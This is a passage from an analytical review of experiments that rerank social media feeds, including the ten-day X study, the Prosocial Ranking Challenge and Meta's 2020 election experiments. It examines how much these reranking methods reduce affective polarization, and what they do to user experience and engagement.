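The interview helped, but the reminder made no clear difference, which suggests that the benefit didn't come simply from having a second try. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feed from their first description. They found the interview no more demanding than writing a second description and slightly less frustrating, although some complained about waiting for the model to reply.

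The other 29% preferred their own first attempt. Many of them found the interview feed too narrow, and one called it "extremely repetitive". Extra requirements could also outweigh the main one. A participant who wanted posts about Star Wars got fewer of them after the interview, apparently because few posts in the set met all the other conditions. Popowski and colleagues suggest searching a larger set, or warning people when few posts match their wishes. Like Alexandria, their system scores posts one at a time, so it can't balance different kinds of content across the feed.

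It's also hard to tell whether the description reflects the person's preferences or the model's. In one example, a person asked in two sentences for unbiased, reliable news. The interview turned this into a page of rules that favored news about the United States and marked down posts urging people to call their representatives. Participants often adopted the model's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues regard this as a normal part of working out what one wants, and participants could correct the description before the system used it. But if the model often suggests "neutral, factual" to many people, their feeds could become more alike.

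The interviews may also have made people pickier. People who were interviewed rated the feed based on their first description lower than people in the other group rated theirs. The team compared the new feeds only with the feeds based on those first descriptions, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the new feeds to what Bluesky or X would have shown them.

Participants judged their feeds within minutes of requesting them. One participant, who asked for quick, factual updates on the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners, might like twenty such posts that day but find them tiresome by the end of the week.

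## A ten-day experiment on X that moved hostile political posts up or down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested reranking on people's live X feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign, rather than on a prepared feed viewed for seven minutes. A browser extension moved hostile political posts down for one group and up for another. After a week, the first group felt about two degrees warmer toward the other party than its control group did, and the second felt about two degrees colder. This is good evidence that the changed feeds affected people's feelings, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect and doesn't show whether people reacted to the hostility or to the amount of politics.

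### Who took part

Piccardi and colleagues (2024 preprint) recruited participants between July 7 and August 14, 2024, through Bovitz and CloudResearch, two companies that supply people for surveys. They wanted US adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans and used X on a computer. The extension scrolled through about 180 posts in each volunteer's For You feed, and the team accepted only people whose feeds had at least 5% of posts about politics or social issues. This filter excluded about a quarter of the people who reached this step.

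About 5,600 people started the screening and 1,662 joined the study. Many of the others were on phones or other devices that couldn't run the extension. 1,256 people finished, and each received $20. The team excluded anyone who loaded the feed fewer than ten times. They found no sign that one group lost more people than the other, or different kinds of people, either of which could have biased the results.

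Two experiments ran in parallel, each with its own control group. The reduced-exposure experiment had 727 participants and the increased-exposure experiment had 529. For the first three days, the extension left every feed alone while the team recorded what people normally saw and felt. For the next seven days, it changed the treatment groups' feeds. Participants rated the other party on a feeling thermometer before the study and again the day after it ended. They also occasionally answered the same question in a yellow box among the posts.

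### How much hostile content people saw

Piccardi and colleagues' extension looked for posts expressing eight attitudes taken from Voelkel and colleagues (2024), who tested 25 ways of reducing such attitudes in people. On X, support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and violence tended to occur together. Dislike, refusal of contact, general distrust and skepticism toward inconvenient facts tended to form a second group, and opposition to cooperation did not group with the others.

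During the first three days, 32% of the posts people saw were political. A third of those had at least four features and so counted as hostile, making up 10.6% of all posts seen. Someone who saw the median of 94 posts a day would have seen about ten hostile ones.

Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) lists calls for violence and for jailing the other party's supporters as examples of hostile content. But the most common features were unwillingness to have contact with the other side, skepticism toward inconvenient facts, and dislike of the other side. The experiment is therefore probably better evidence about everyday contempt than about calls for violence. The label is also rough, because GPT-4's labels for skepticism toward facts had often differed from those of Jia and colleagues, and the live experiment used an older model.

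Once the changes began, people in the reduced-exposure group saw 91.2% fewer hostile posts than their control group. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the lead researchers, said in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*. The demoted posts were still in the feed, but presumably few people scrolled far enough to see them.

Adding hostile posts was harder, and people in the increased-exposure group saw only 23.1% more of them than their control group. About once every 30 posts, the extension inserted a hostile post that X had recommended in the past 24 hours to another participant with the same political leaning. It picked each one at random from the 100 available posts with the highest hostility scores.

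### Two degrees, give or take two

The table shows how much warmer or colder people felt toward the other party than their control group did.

| Experiment | When people answered | Difference in degrees | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced exposure | In the feed | +3.24 | 1.21 to 5.27 |
| Reduced exposure | The day after | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Increased exposure | In the feed | −2.56 | −4.53 to −0.59 |
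| Increased exposure | The day after | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The analysis of the later survey adjusts for each person's rating before the study, which makes the estimates more precise than a plain comparison of averages. Both intervals for the day after still nearly reach zero, so either experiment would be easy to doubt alone. They are more convincing together because the ratings of two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the team had predicted. If the two effects are equal in size, pooling them gives about 2.3 degrees, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.8.

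The true effect could still be a good deal smaller than 2 degrees. Using a pilot study with 70 people, the team planned for a 95% chance of detecting a 2-degree effect. The published intervals are too wide for that, and imply a chance of about 50% in the reduced-exposure experiment and 40% in the increased-exposure one, at least for the later survey. To be statistically significant, an estimate had to be at least about 1.95 degrees in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second, and both results only just passed. Estimates that just pass such a high threshold tend to be too large, because a sample that happened to give a smaller estimate would have missed it.

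In the reduced-exposure experiment, the effect measured in the feed looks stronger, but the 3.24 degrees may include an immediate reaction to a single post. The extension put the question just after a hostile post in the control group's feed, while the treatment group saw it in the same position with the hostile post removed. The later survey is better evidence of a change that lasts after people stop scrolling, even if only for a day.

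The team also found that three features of posts were associated with colder feelings by the end: dislike of the other party's supporters, opposition to cooperation, and skepticism toward facts that favor the other side. The extension didn't vary these features separately, and some of them tend to appear in the same posts, so these associations are better treated as leads for future experiments than as findings about causes.

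### "Three years" of polarization

Stanford University describes the two-point shift as equal to about three years of change in the US population. The conversion is simple. The preprint equates 2.11 degrees with 3 years and 2.48 degrees with 3.6, so it must assume that Americans cool toward the other party by about 0.7 degrees a year:

years = change in degrees / 0.7

The confidence interval for reduced exposure converts to between about two and a half months and nearly six years of polarization under this formula. By the same formula, the 5-degree difference in Jia and colleagues' first experiment would mean that about seven minutes of reading undid seven years of polarization.

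The arithmetic is correct, but it equates a slow national trend with a rating that people gave the day after a week-long experiment, and that rating might have drifted back the following week. The comparison can also make readers think of the effect as a rate. Northeastern Global News, for example, follows the three-year figure by pointing out that the experiment lasted a single week. Nothing in the experiment suggests that people would keep warming by 2.11 degrees a week, which would make them 21 degrees warmer after ten weeks.

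The comparison is sensible for a whole country, because national averages move slowly and a lasting two-degree shift would be notable. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that two degrees may look small but is meaningful in polarization research. For an individual, the shift is slight: ratings in Jia and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, so the effect here is about 0.1 standard deviations.

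The abstract of the *Science* article reports changes only in feelings toward the other party and in emotions, not in support for democracy. Participants also answered questions before and after the experiment about partisan violence, undemocratic practices and several other attitudes, according to the data files that Piccardi and colleagues released (2025).

### Anger and sadness

People who were shown fewer hostile posts felt 5.05 points less angry and 3.68 points less sad while scrolling than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. With more hostile posts, anger rose by 5.13 points and sadness by 4.38. Neither change to the feed made people noticeably calmer or more excited.

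None of these emotional effects showed up in the survey the day after, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that they were probably short-lived. The survey question makes this less clear, because people had to report how often they had felt each emotion "while reading social media like Twitter/X last week", when the extension was changing their feeds. Even if the anger passed as soon as they closed the app, accurate answers should have included it. Perhaps people don't remember small differences in mood, or a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time" is too coarse to pick them up. The question also covered other social media, which the extension didn't change.

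The posts inserted in the increased-exposure experiment made participants angrier and sadder than they would otherwise have been. This weakens Piccardi and colleagues' argument that the experiment added no risk, since X already reorders feeds and every inserted post was already on the site. A better defence is that participants had agreed to take part, could leave at any time, and saw few extra posts (a median of about five a day).

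### Less time on X

In the preprint, the team found no significant effect on time spent, visits, likes, reposts or replies, and suggested that a platform could make this change at little cost to its business. But according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the published article found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes.

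A user can like fewer posts in total but a larger share of the posts they see. Suppose someone normally sees 1,000 posts and likes 50 of them, or 5%. With the new feed, they see 800 and like 44, or 5.5%. They may well enjoy the new feed more, but they see 200 fewer posts, which leaves a company that sells ads between posts with fewer places to put them.

Another browser-extension experiment had a similar result. Researchers hid toxic posts instead of moving them down, and people spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, according to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025).

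Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the link between this content and engagement gives platforms a powerful reason not to reduce polarization. The preprint complicates this slightly, because political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Platforms may therefore have a commercial incentive to show political posts in general, including hostile ones.

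The drop in use also affects how to interpret the main result. If people with calmer feeds spent less time on X, some of their extra warmth could come from seeing less of it. That warmth would still be an effect of the new ranking, but not of reading kinder posts.

### Less hostility or less politics?

Moving hostile political posts down also makes a feed less political. If the usual mix of other posts filled the gaps, the share of politics would have fallen from about 32% to about 25%. People might have felt warmer toward the other party because they saw fewer reminders of it, rather than because they saw less hostility. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need another group for whom the extension moved down the same number of civil political posts.

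The increased-exposure experiment has this problem too, and its treatment group also got extra posts from other people's feeds, while the control group got none. Any difference between the groups might come from the hostility, from the extra politics, or from material that X hadn't chosen for that person. Adding moderate political posts from the same source to the control group's feeds would have better isolated the effect of hostility.

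The two effects are also oddly similar in size. The average participant saw 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile. Cutting those by 91.2% removes about 15 a day, while raising them by 23.1% adds only about four. If every hostile post had the same effect, the increase should have cooled people's feelings by about half a degree, but it cooled them by 2.48 degrees.

One possible reason is that the inserted posts were unusually nasty, since they came from the top of the hostility ranking. ScienceBlog describes them as fewer but more intense. People may also react more to a new irritation than to the absence of a familiar one. Or it could be chance, because half a degree is well inside the interval for increased exposure. The estimates are too imprecise to show how much the effect grows with the number of hostile posts.

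### Could participants have guessed?

People in an experiment sometimes work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Participants knew the extension would alter their feeds but not whether they would see more or less hostility, The Decoder reports. Afterwards, 74.2% said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, and the rest guessed at changes the team hadn't made.

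Participants probably didn't produce these results by trying to please the researchers. The repeated questions about the other party must have revealed the topic, but both the treatment and control groups got them. Participants would also have needed to know which group they were in, and it seems that hardly anyone did.

### How far the result carries

Gayo Avello praises the design but notes that the sample contains only people who used X in a web browser and were willing to install a plugin. According to the preprint, the team told participants to visit X every day and only in a web browser. Anyone who also checked it on a phone would have seen X's usual order there, which would make the measured effect smaller than that of a fully reranked feed.

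The 5% filter, by contrast, probably makes the effect look larger than it would be across a whole platform. A platform would rerank everyone's feed, while the

experiment included only people who see some politics, which is a reasonable group for testing the idea. If the people the filter excluded would have shown no effect, the average for everyone who reached it would be about 1.6 degrees instead of 2.11.

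Stanford University calls the effect bipartisan, but the *Science* abstract reports only that the team detected no differences between the parties. Two-thirds of the people who finished were Democrats. If the reduced-exposure experiment had the same mix, it included about 250 Republicans, and a confidence interval for the difference between the parties would stretch about 4 degrees either way, twice the size of the effect. The study might well have missed it if Republicans responded much more than Democrats, or hardly at all. It also provides little evidence about countries with several large parties, where there may be no single "other side" to rate.

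The timing was also unusual, because during those weeks a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the race. Quattrociocchi warns that the heated period may have made people more sensitive to hostile posts. Jia told Northeastern Global News that the variety of events helped the team understand partisan hostility. Both could be right, since an effect is easier to find in a tense summer, but its usual size is hard to estimate from that period.

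The Facebook and Instagram experiments during the 2020 election found little or no change in polarization from chronological feeds. Some coverage presented the new result as a contradiction of those experiments, and Gayo Avello says it directly challenges them. Quattrociocchi's view that it helps reconcile the mixed evidence is more convincing. He thinks changing whose views people see may do little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. But Piccardi and colleagues didn't include a chronological feed, and in Jia and colleagues' first experiment, a chronological feed did about as well as moving hostile posts to the bottom. It is still unknown whether targeting hostile posts works better than chronological order on a live feed.

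Another team could run that comparison without asking X, using the code Piccardi and colleagues have released for their extension. Experiments on platform features generally need the company's cooperation and rarely get it, as Joshua Tucker and Jenny Allen note in their response to the study, which appears in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a New York University research center. Repeating the experiment with several thousand people, including a group that sees a chronological feed and a group that sees less political content of every kind, would answer many of these doubts.

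It would also need to last longer. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effects persist, but argue that a platform using this ranking would apply it continuously. That addresses the worry that people would cool again once the experiment stopped, but it doesn't show what happens while the ranking stays on. People might keep warming, level off after a few days, or get used to the calmer feed and drift back. Finding out takes a trial of months, like the one Stray and colleagues ran.

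## A six-month experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit that compared five rankers

Stray and colleagues' Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five rankers on people's live feeds from September 2024 to February 2025, through the US presidential election and Donald Trump's inauguration. On average, the rankers lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. They also made people's reported experiences of social media slightly worse, and the statistical evidence for this effect is stronger. The trial was much larger and longer than the ten-day experiment on X, but most of its follow-up answers came after only one or two months of reranking.

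### A competition to design a better feed

In January 2024, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, announced the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a contest with $60,000 in prizes. Entrants had to submit a program that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. According to the contest's *Frequently Asked Questions*, academic judges looked for changes that seemed like a good idea and had a plausible theory of why they would have a measurable effect. Whether a change seems like a good idea is a value judgement, so the judges helped to decide what counted as "prosocial".

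The Prosocial Ranking Challenge drew 21 entries, and its judges picked eight finalists, whose ideas were published. One finalist proposed showing a warning against scrolling further when the feed had run out of good posts. Another proposed ranking moral outrage and links to low-quality news sites lower. Recruiting enough people to test one ranker cost about $50,000, so most of the finalists' rankers never ran on a live feed.

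Three of the five rankers came from a competition. The researchers chose the other two themselves, and both use the Perspective classifiers made by Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw partly funded these two arms (groups of participants who get the same treatment), and three people who work on the classifiers are among the paper's authors. The team registered its plans for both arms before they started, which limits how far a funder's interests could have influenced the analysis. One competition judge, Magdalena Wojcieszak, was also on a winning team, though the rules barred judges from judging entries in which they had an interest.

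### What each ranker did to a feed

The two Perspective rankers only changed the order of posts and comments. "Uprank Bridging" moved up ones that scored high for qualities such as compassion and curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did the same and also moved down ones with insults, threats or moral outrage. Both moved the average post by about 30% of the length of the batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

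Add News left existing posts in the feed and inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable. It gave a quarter of the weight to left-leaning outlets, half to moderate ones and a quarter to right-leaning ones. It picked stories similar to posts the person had recently been shown, and limited them to 15% of what the person saw in a day.

Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of each batch with posts that contradict expectations about liberals or conservatives. The instructions for its language model, GPT-4o, give the example of Texas producing more solar energy than California. The ranker also compared posts with the political opinions each participant had given in the first survey, to find posts where the participant would probably trust the source but disagree with the message, or distrust the source but agree with the message. The theory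 is that people overestimate how extreme and how alike their opponents are, and that a surprising post from a credible source can correct this.

Diverse Approval also replaced political posts, using a model's predictions of what average Republicans and Democrats would both value. Its designers adjusted it several times during the experiment, for example by widening its list of news sources in October and removing local politics in November.

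Only the Perspective arms tested reranking in the strict sense. The other three added posts, so any effect could come from the new posts or from the ones they displaced. If Add News puts 15 news stories among the first 100 posts, a reader who stops at 100 misses 15 posts they would otherwise have seen. Comparing Add News with a group that received 15 posts about cooking instead would have shown how much of the effect came from the news itself.

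### From 255,449 people to 3,739

Participants had to use at least one of the platforms in Chrome on a computer, and at least 30% of their social media use had to be on a computer. They received $5 for each of two later surveys. Recruiting them cost more than $400,000, and the team says recruitment nearly exhausted the US market for survey participants for a few weeks.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
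| Started the screening survey | 255,449 |
| Qualified for the study | 90,700 |
| Installed the browser extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey | 16,823 |
| Kept the extension for a week and entered the analysis | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey in the week before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the survey before the inauguration | 3,739 |

The biggest loss of participants after installation came in the first week, and the rankers can't have caused it because everyone saw an unaltered feed for at least their first 14 days. Later losses could have biased the results if one feed had driven away a certain kind of person, but the treatment and control groups completed the later surveys at almost the same rate. The small share who stayed may still differ from ordinary users. About 62% were Democrats or leaned that way, and all of them were willing to keep a research extension installed.

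The extension assigned people at random, with a two-in-seven chance of being in the control group and a one-in-seven chance of getting each ranker. As in the ten-day experiment, the control group's feed had the same delay but kept its original order.

The project lasted six months, but people had used the new feeds for less time than that when they answered the follow-up surveys. The Perspective rankers started on September 6. The other three started on X and Reddit on October 5 or 6, and on Facebook on October 21. When people answered the pre-election survey, those three had been running for about four weeks on X and Reddit, and for one or two on Facebook. The main analysis combines that survey, which supplied about 60% of the follow-up responses, with the January survey. By January, people had been using the new feeds for between three and a little over four months.

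### A very small fall in polarization

The main measure combines two feeling thermometers with two questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. After putting all four answers on a common scale, the team calculated:

index = (w_own − w_other + f_own − f_other) / 4

Here w is warmth toward a party's supporters and f is comfort with having them as friends. The index falls if people warm toward the other party, cool toward their own, or both.

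In the team's planned analysis, which combined all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. A change of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 49th. The table shows how each ranker changed this index and a separate index of user experience. The confidence intervals are based on the paper's standard errors.

| Ranker | Polarization index | 95% confidence interval | User experience |
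|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 | −0.068 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 | −0.064 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 | −0.025 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 | −0.010 |
| All five | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 | −0.038 |

Only two rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic," had significant effects on polarization by themselves. The latter may have done better than "Uprank Bridging" because it also penalized toxicity, or the difference may be due to chance. The intervals for these two Perspective rankers overlap heavily, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell them apart. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, a guide to design ideas and the evidence for them, cautiously suggests that a feed has to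 push hostile posts down as well as kind ones up, and classes "Uprank Bridging" as a single null result.

Diverse Approval's result is also hard to interpret. The idea may not work, or the model's unchecked predictions about voters may have led it to pick the wrong posts.

All five rankers appeared to reduce polarization. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, finds this the most striking result and takes it as a sign that the platforms' usual ranking tends to polarize, so most alternatives would be an improvement. If the five estimates were independent, five useless rankers would all appear to reduce polarization only 3% of the time. But the estimates share a control group, and if people in that group happened to become slightly more hostile during the election, all five rankers would look good. Allowing for this raises the chance to about 11%. The agreement is therefore mildly encouraging,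 but much weaker evidence than agreement between five separate experiments would be.

### Ten outcomes and one headline

The study's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists ten primary outcomes, including mental health, political knowledge and time on social media. Affective polarization is fourth on the list and is not marked as the main one.

The paper doesn't report a correction for testing so many outcomes. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.005, where the p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the rankers had no effect. The user experience result would pass, with a p-value of about 0.002, but the polarization result would fail, at about 0.02.

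That correction is overly strict here because four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarization, so the team didn't pick that outcome out of ten after seeing the results. The finding also holds when the analysis includes everyone who kept the extension for two days, or only those who kept it for two weeks. The finding is moderate evidence of a very small effect, which a second study of the same size could easily miss.

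### Warmer toward opponents or cooler toward allies

The thermometer gap between the two parties averaged about 40 degrees, and the rankers narrowed it by 1.5 degrees. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from about −3.0 to 0.1 degrees, so it just includes zero. The significance level in the paper's abstract is for the full index, which includes the friendship questions.

Suppose someone rates their own party at 75 degrees and the other at 35. The gap narrows from 40 to 38.5 if they warm toward the other party by 1.5 degrees, or if they cool toward their own by 1.5 degrees and their rating of the other stays the same. Many people would welcome the first change, but the second might only mean that the person is tired of politics.

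The experiment seems to have made people more positive about the other party and less positive about their own, by 0.025 and 0.028 standard deviations respectively when the thermometer and friendship answers are combined. Neither change is statistically significant separately, so the data don't establish that people came to like their opponents more.

The 2.1-degree effect that Piccardi and colleagues found in the ten-day experiment on X was for warmth toward the other party only. If the thermometer answers in Stray and colleagues' six-month study split in the same proportions as the combined ones, about 0.7 of its 1.5 degrees came from warmth toward opponents, which is roughly a third of the ten-day effect. Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* presents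 the two results as the start of a replicable line of research.

Both estimates are imprecise, so the studies don't contradict each other, and there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in the longer one. Piccardi and colleagues chose people with political feeds and told them to use X every day, only in a browser. The extension had less opportunity to affect people in the longer study. Before the reranking, the median participant with usage data had spent 2.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 46 seconds on Reddit and 13 seconds on X, counting only time on the computer.

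Stray and colleagues also equate their result with reversing two and a half years of rising polarization, at 0.6 degrees a year. This conversion at least uses the right measure, since the 0.6 degrees refers to the gap between the parties. But the confidence interval runs from no reversal to about five years.

Weekly questions inside the feed detected no change in people's feelings while they were scrolling, although the ten-day experiment had found one. The estimate for warmth toward the other party was in the colder direction, but with only about 2,700 answers it was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

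### Trust, violence and knowledge of the news

The paper reports that trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Only one ranker, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", had a significant effect by itself. The team takes the increase as a sign that people became more open to those outside their party. Trust was a secondary outcome, and the interval for the increase narrowly excludes zero.

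The direction of the effect on trust is also uncertain. On the printed questionnaire, 0 means that most people can be trusted and 100 means that you can't be too careful, so a higher number means less trust. The researchers may well have reversed the scores before analysing them, as is common, but they don't report doing so. If they didn't, the rankers made people more wary.

The team found no significant effects on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how much the other party supports it. People can report slightly less hostility in a survey without changing on any of these measures. Stray and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether affective polarization leads to political violence.

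To measure news knowledge, the researchers asked participants whether five recent headlines were true, after altering two or three to make them false (for example, "Google is not an illegal monopoly, federal court rules"). Add News was designed to improve this knowledge, but people who had it scored slightly worse than the control group, by 0.089 standard deviations. That difference could easily be chance, but the interval makes an improvement of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely.

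Across all rankers, Republicans' scores fell by 0.147 standard deviations, while Democrats' scores didn't clearly change. The team had planned to compare the parties, but this is one of many subgroup results, some of which will be flukes. The scores are also a rough measure of what someone knows, because the test used only five headlines.

### Minutes gained and lost

The paper's title refers to less polarization "without sacrificing engagement". The reported average change in time spent was −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7% less), −0.20 on Reddit (about 11% less) and +0.32 on X (about 11% more). The changes are small in minutes, but participants didn't spend long on the sites.

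Stafford points out that, despite the title, time spent fell on two of the three platforms. Across all three, it fell by an estimated 0.19 minutes, or about 2%, which was not statistically significant. But the platforms belong to different companies, so a gain on X would not help Meta.

The separate results show how much depends on the ranker. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

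| Ranker | Facebook (minutes a day) | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Simple average of the five | −0.29 | +0.13 | −0.12 |
| Average reported in the paper | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

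The last two rows differ because the reported average appears to cover only two rankers. A coincidence is very unlikely, because both this average and the one for likes, comments and shares match the paper's separate estimates for the two Perspective rankers almost to the third decimal place on every platform.

A likely explanation is the statistical model, which compares people only with others who joined at the same time and who, on the same date, are the same number of days from the start of their reranking. The control group had no real start date, so the team assigned most of its members the early September date used for the Perspective rankers. As a result, the three rankers that started in October have almost nobody to be compared with and contribute almost nothing to the average. The polarization result comes from a simpler model without this problem.

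The time results may also look more certain than they are. The team calculated margins of error for the survey results in the usual way, treating each participant's answers as a group, but it used a different method for the time results, partly to increase the chance of detecting effects.

Prosocial Ranking Challenge says the team doesn't know why people spent more time on X but less on Facebook and Reddit. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that the new feeds were a relief. Another possibility is that some people moved from Facebook to X, since the extension changed both at once. In the paper's additional checks, people who hadn't used X before the reranking showed almost no drop in Facebook time (−0.02 minutes a day). That fits a shift between platforms, but the team ran this check for another purpose, and people who use X may differ from those who don't in other ways.

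Two of the researchers had worked on the earlier experiment in which hiding toxic posts cut the time people spent on Facebook. Stalinski reports in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* that people also saw fewer ads, and concludes that platforms face a trade-off. Both results could be right, because hiding posts leaves less to read, whereas the Perspective rankers kept every post and changed the order. The newer study is decent evidence that ranking kinder posts higher doesn't have to reduce the time people spend by much, but it doesn't show that every platform could do this without any loss.

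### Worse experiences

To measure user experience, the team asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). It fell by about 0.05 among Democrats and 0.015 among Republicans. The paper doesn't break the score down by question, so people may have had more bad experiences, fewer good ones, or both.

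Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that it is unpleasant to read things that contradict your beliefs. These explanations for the two rankers' results are more convincing than their suggestion that the rankers replaced political posts people valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. Add News didn't replace anything, and Diverse Approval replaced political posts without a clear drop in users' experience. The designers also had no chance to test their rankers on users and improve them before the experiment.

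Add News had both the largest fall in polarization and the largest fall in user experience. A platform would have to decide whether slightly less polarization is worth a slightly worse user experience. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the better choice, because its effect on polarization was about the same and its fall in user experience was small enough to be due to chance.

### Would the effect be larger on a real platform?

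Stray and colleagues expect that the effect would be larger if feeds were reranked on phones too. The extension didn't work on phones, where most people do most of their scrolling, so participants still saw their usual feeds there. If half of someone's use was on a phone and the effect grew in proportion to use, reranking both devices would double it, from 0.027 to 0.054 standard deviations. This argument is reasonable, but it also applies to side effects, so the fall in user experience might double too.

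The team also expects people to influence one another, and cites research in which less polarized people share less polarizing material. Participants' friends still had ordinary feeds, but if a platform changed everyone's feed, each user might also see calmer posts from friends. Writers and politicians might adapt to the new ranking as well. The experiment wasn't designed to measure either effect.

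Its other advantage is that a platform could leave a new ranking on indefinitely. One-off interventions, such as a conversation with an opponent, narrow the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, according to a review the team cites, but the benefit tends to fade. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", but the published analysis doesn't support that. It averages the two follow-up surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew between November and January, and it includes no survey from after people got their old feeds back.

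Some of the researchers have since built MySky, a feed that people can use on Bluesky. It had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026, according to DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. Users set how much weight it gives to engaging posts and to constructive ones. Its popularity shows that thousands of people will use such a feed without being paid, but not that it makes anyone less hostile, because users choose it for themselves. Its score for constructive posts builds on the Perspective classifiers, according to Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), in *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*. Google will close that service at the end of December, so MySky's developers will need a substitute.

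## Other feed experiments and simulations

The two value-based trials on live feeds found small drops in hostility between the parties. Other researchers have changed feeds by simpler rules, such as putting the newest posts first or showing fewer posts from people with similar politics, and found no detectable change in affective polarization. This suggests that a ranking has to target hostile content to have an effect, but the evidence is weak because the experiments also differ in many other ways. In another experiment, researchers hid toxic posts and people became more anxious, depressed and lonely, so removing hostility may also harm users.

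### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Meta worked with outside academics on experiments for the 2020 US presidential election. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not block the results, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Michael Wagner, a professor who assessed the project's rigor, praised the studies but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

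Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for three months. In one, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. The chronological feed did not significantly reduce polarization, either in users' feelings about the parties or in their views on issues.

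For *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), researchers removed all reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan news stories. They also knew less about the news afterwards. Based on Iyer's figures, they spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group. Their polarization didn't change detectably.

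Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether breaking up echo chambers would reduce polarization. They recruited 23,377 Facebook users and, for about half of them, moved down all posts from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics, including posts that weren't about politics. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from sources with no clear leaning rose more (from 25.6% to 35.9%) than the share from sources on the other side (from 20.7% to 27.9%). None of the eight attitudes the team had planned to measure, including affective polarization, changed detectably.

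Removing political ads for six weeks before the same election had no detectable effect on polarization either, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

Nyhan and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, and people also get political information from television, friends and elsewhere. Opinions are hard to change, especially in a heated election. Years of seeing like-minded posts might also have effects that three months of seeing fewer of them can't undo.

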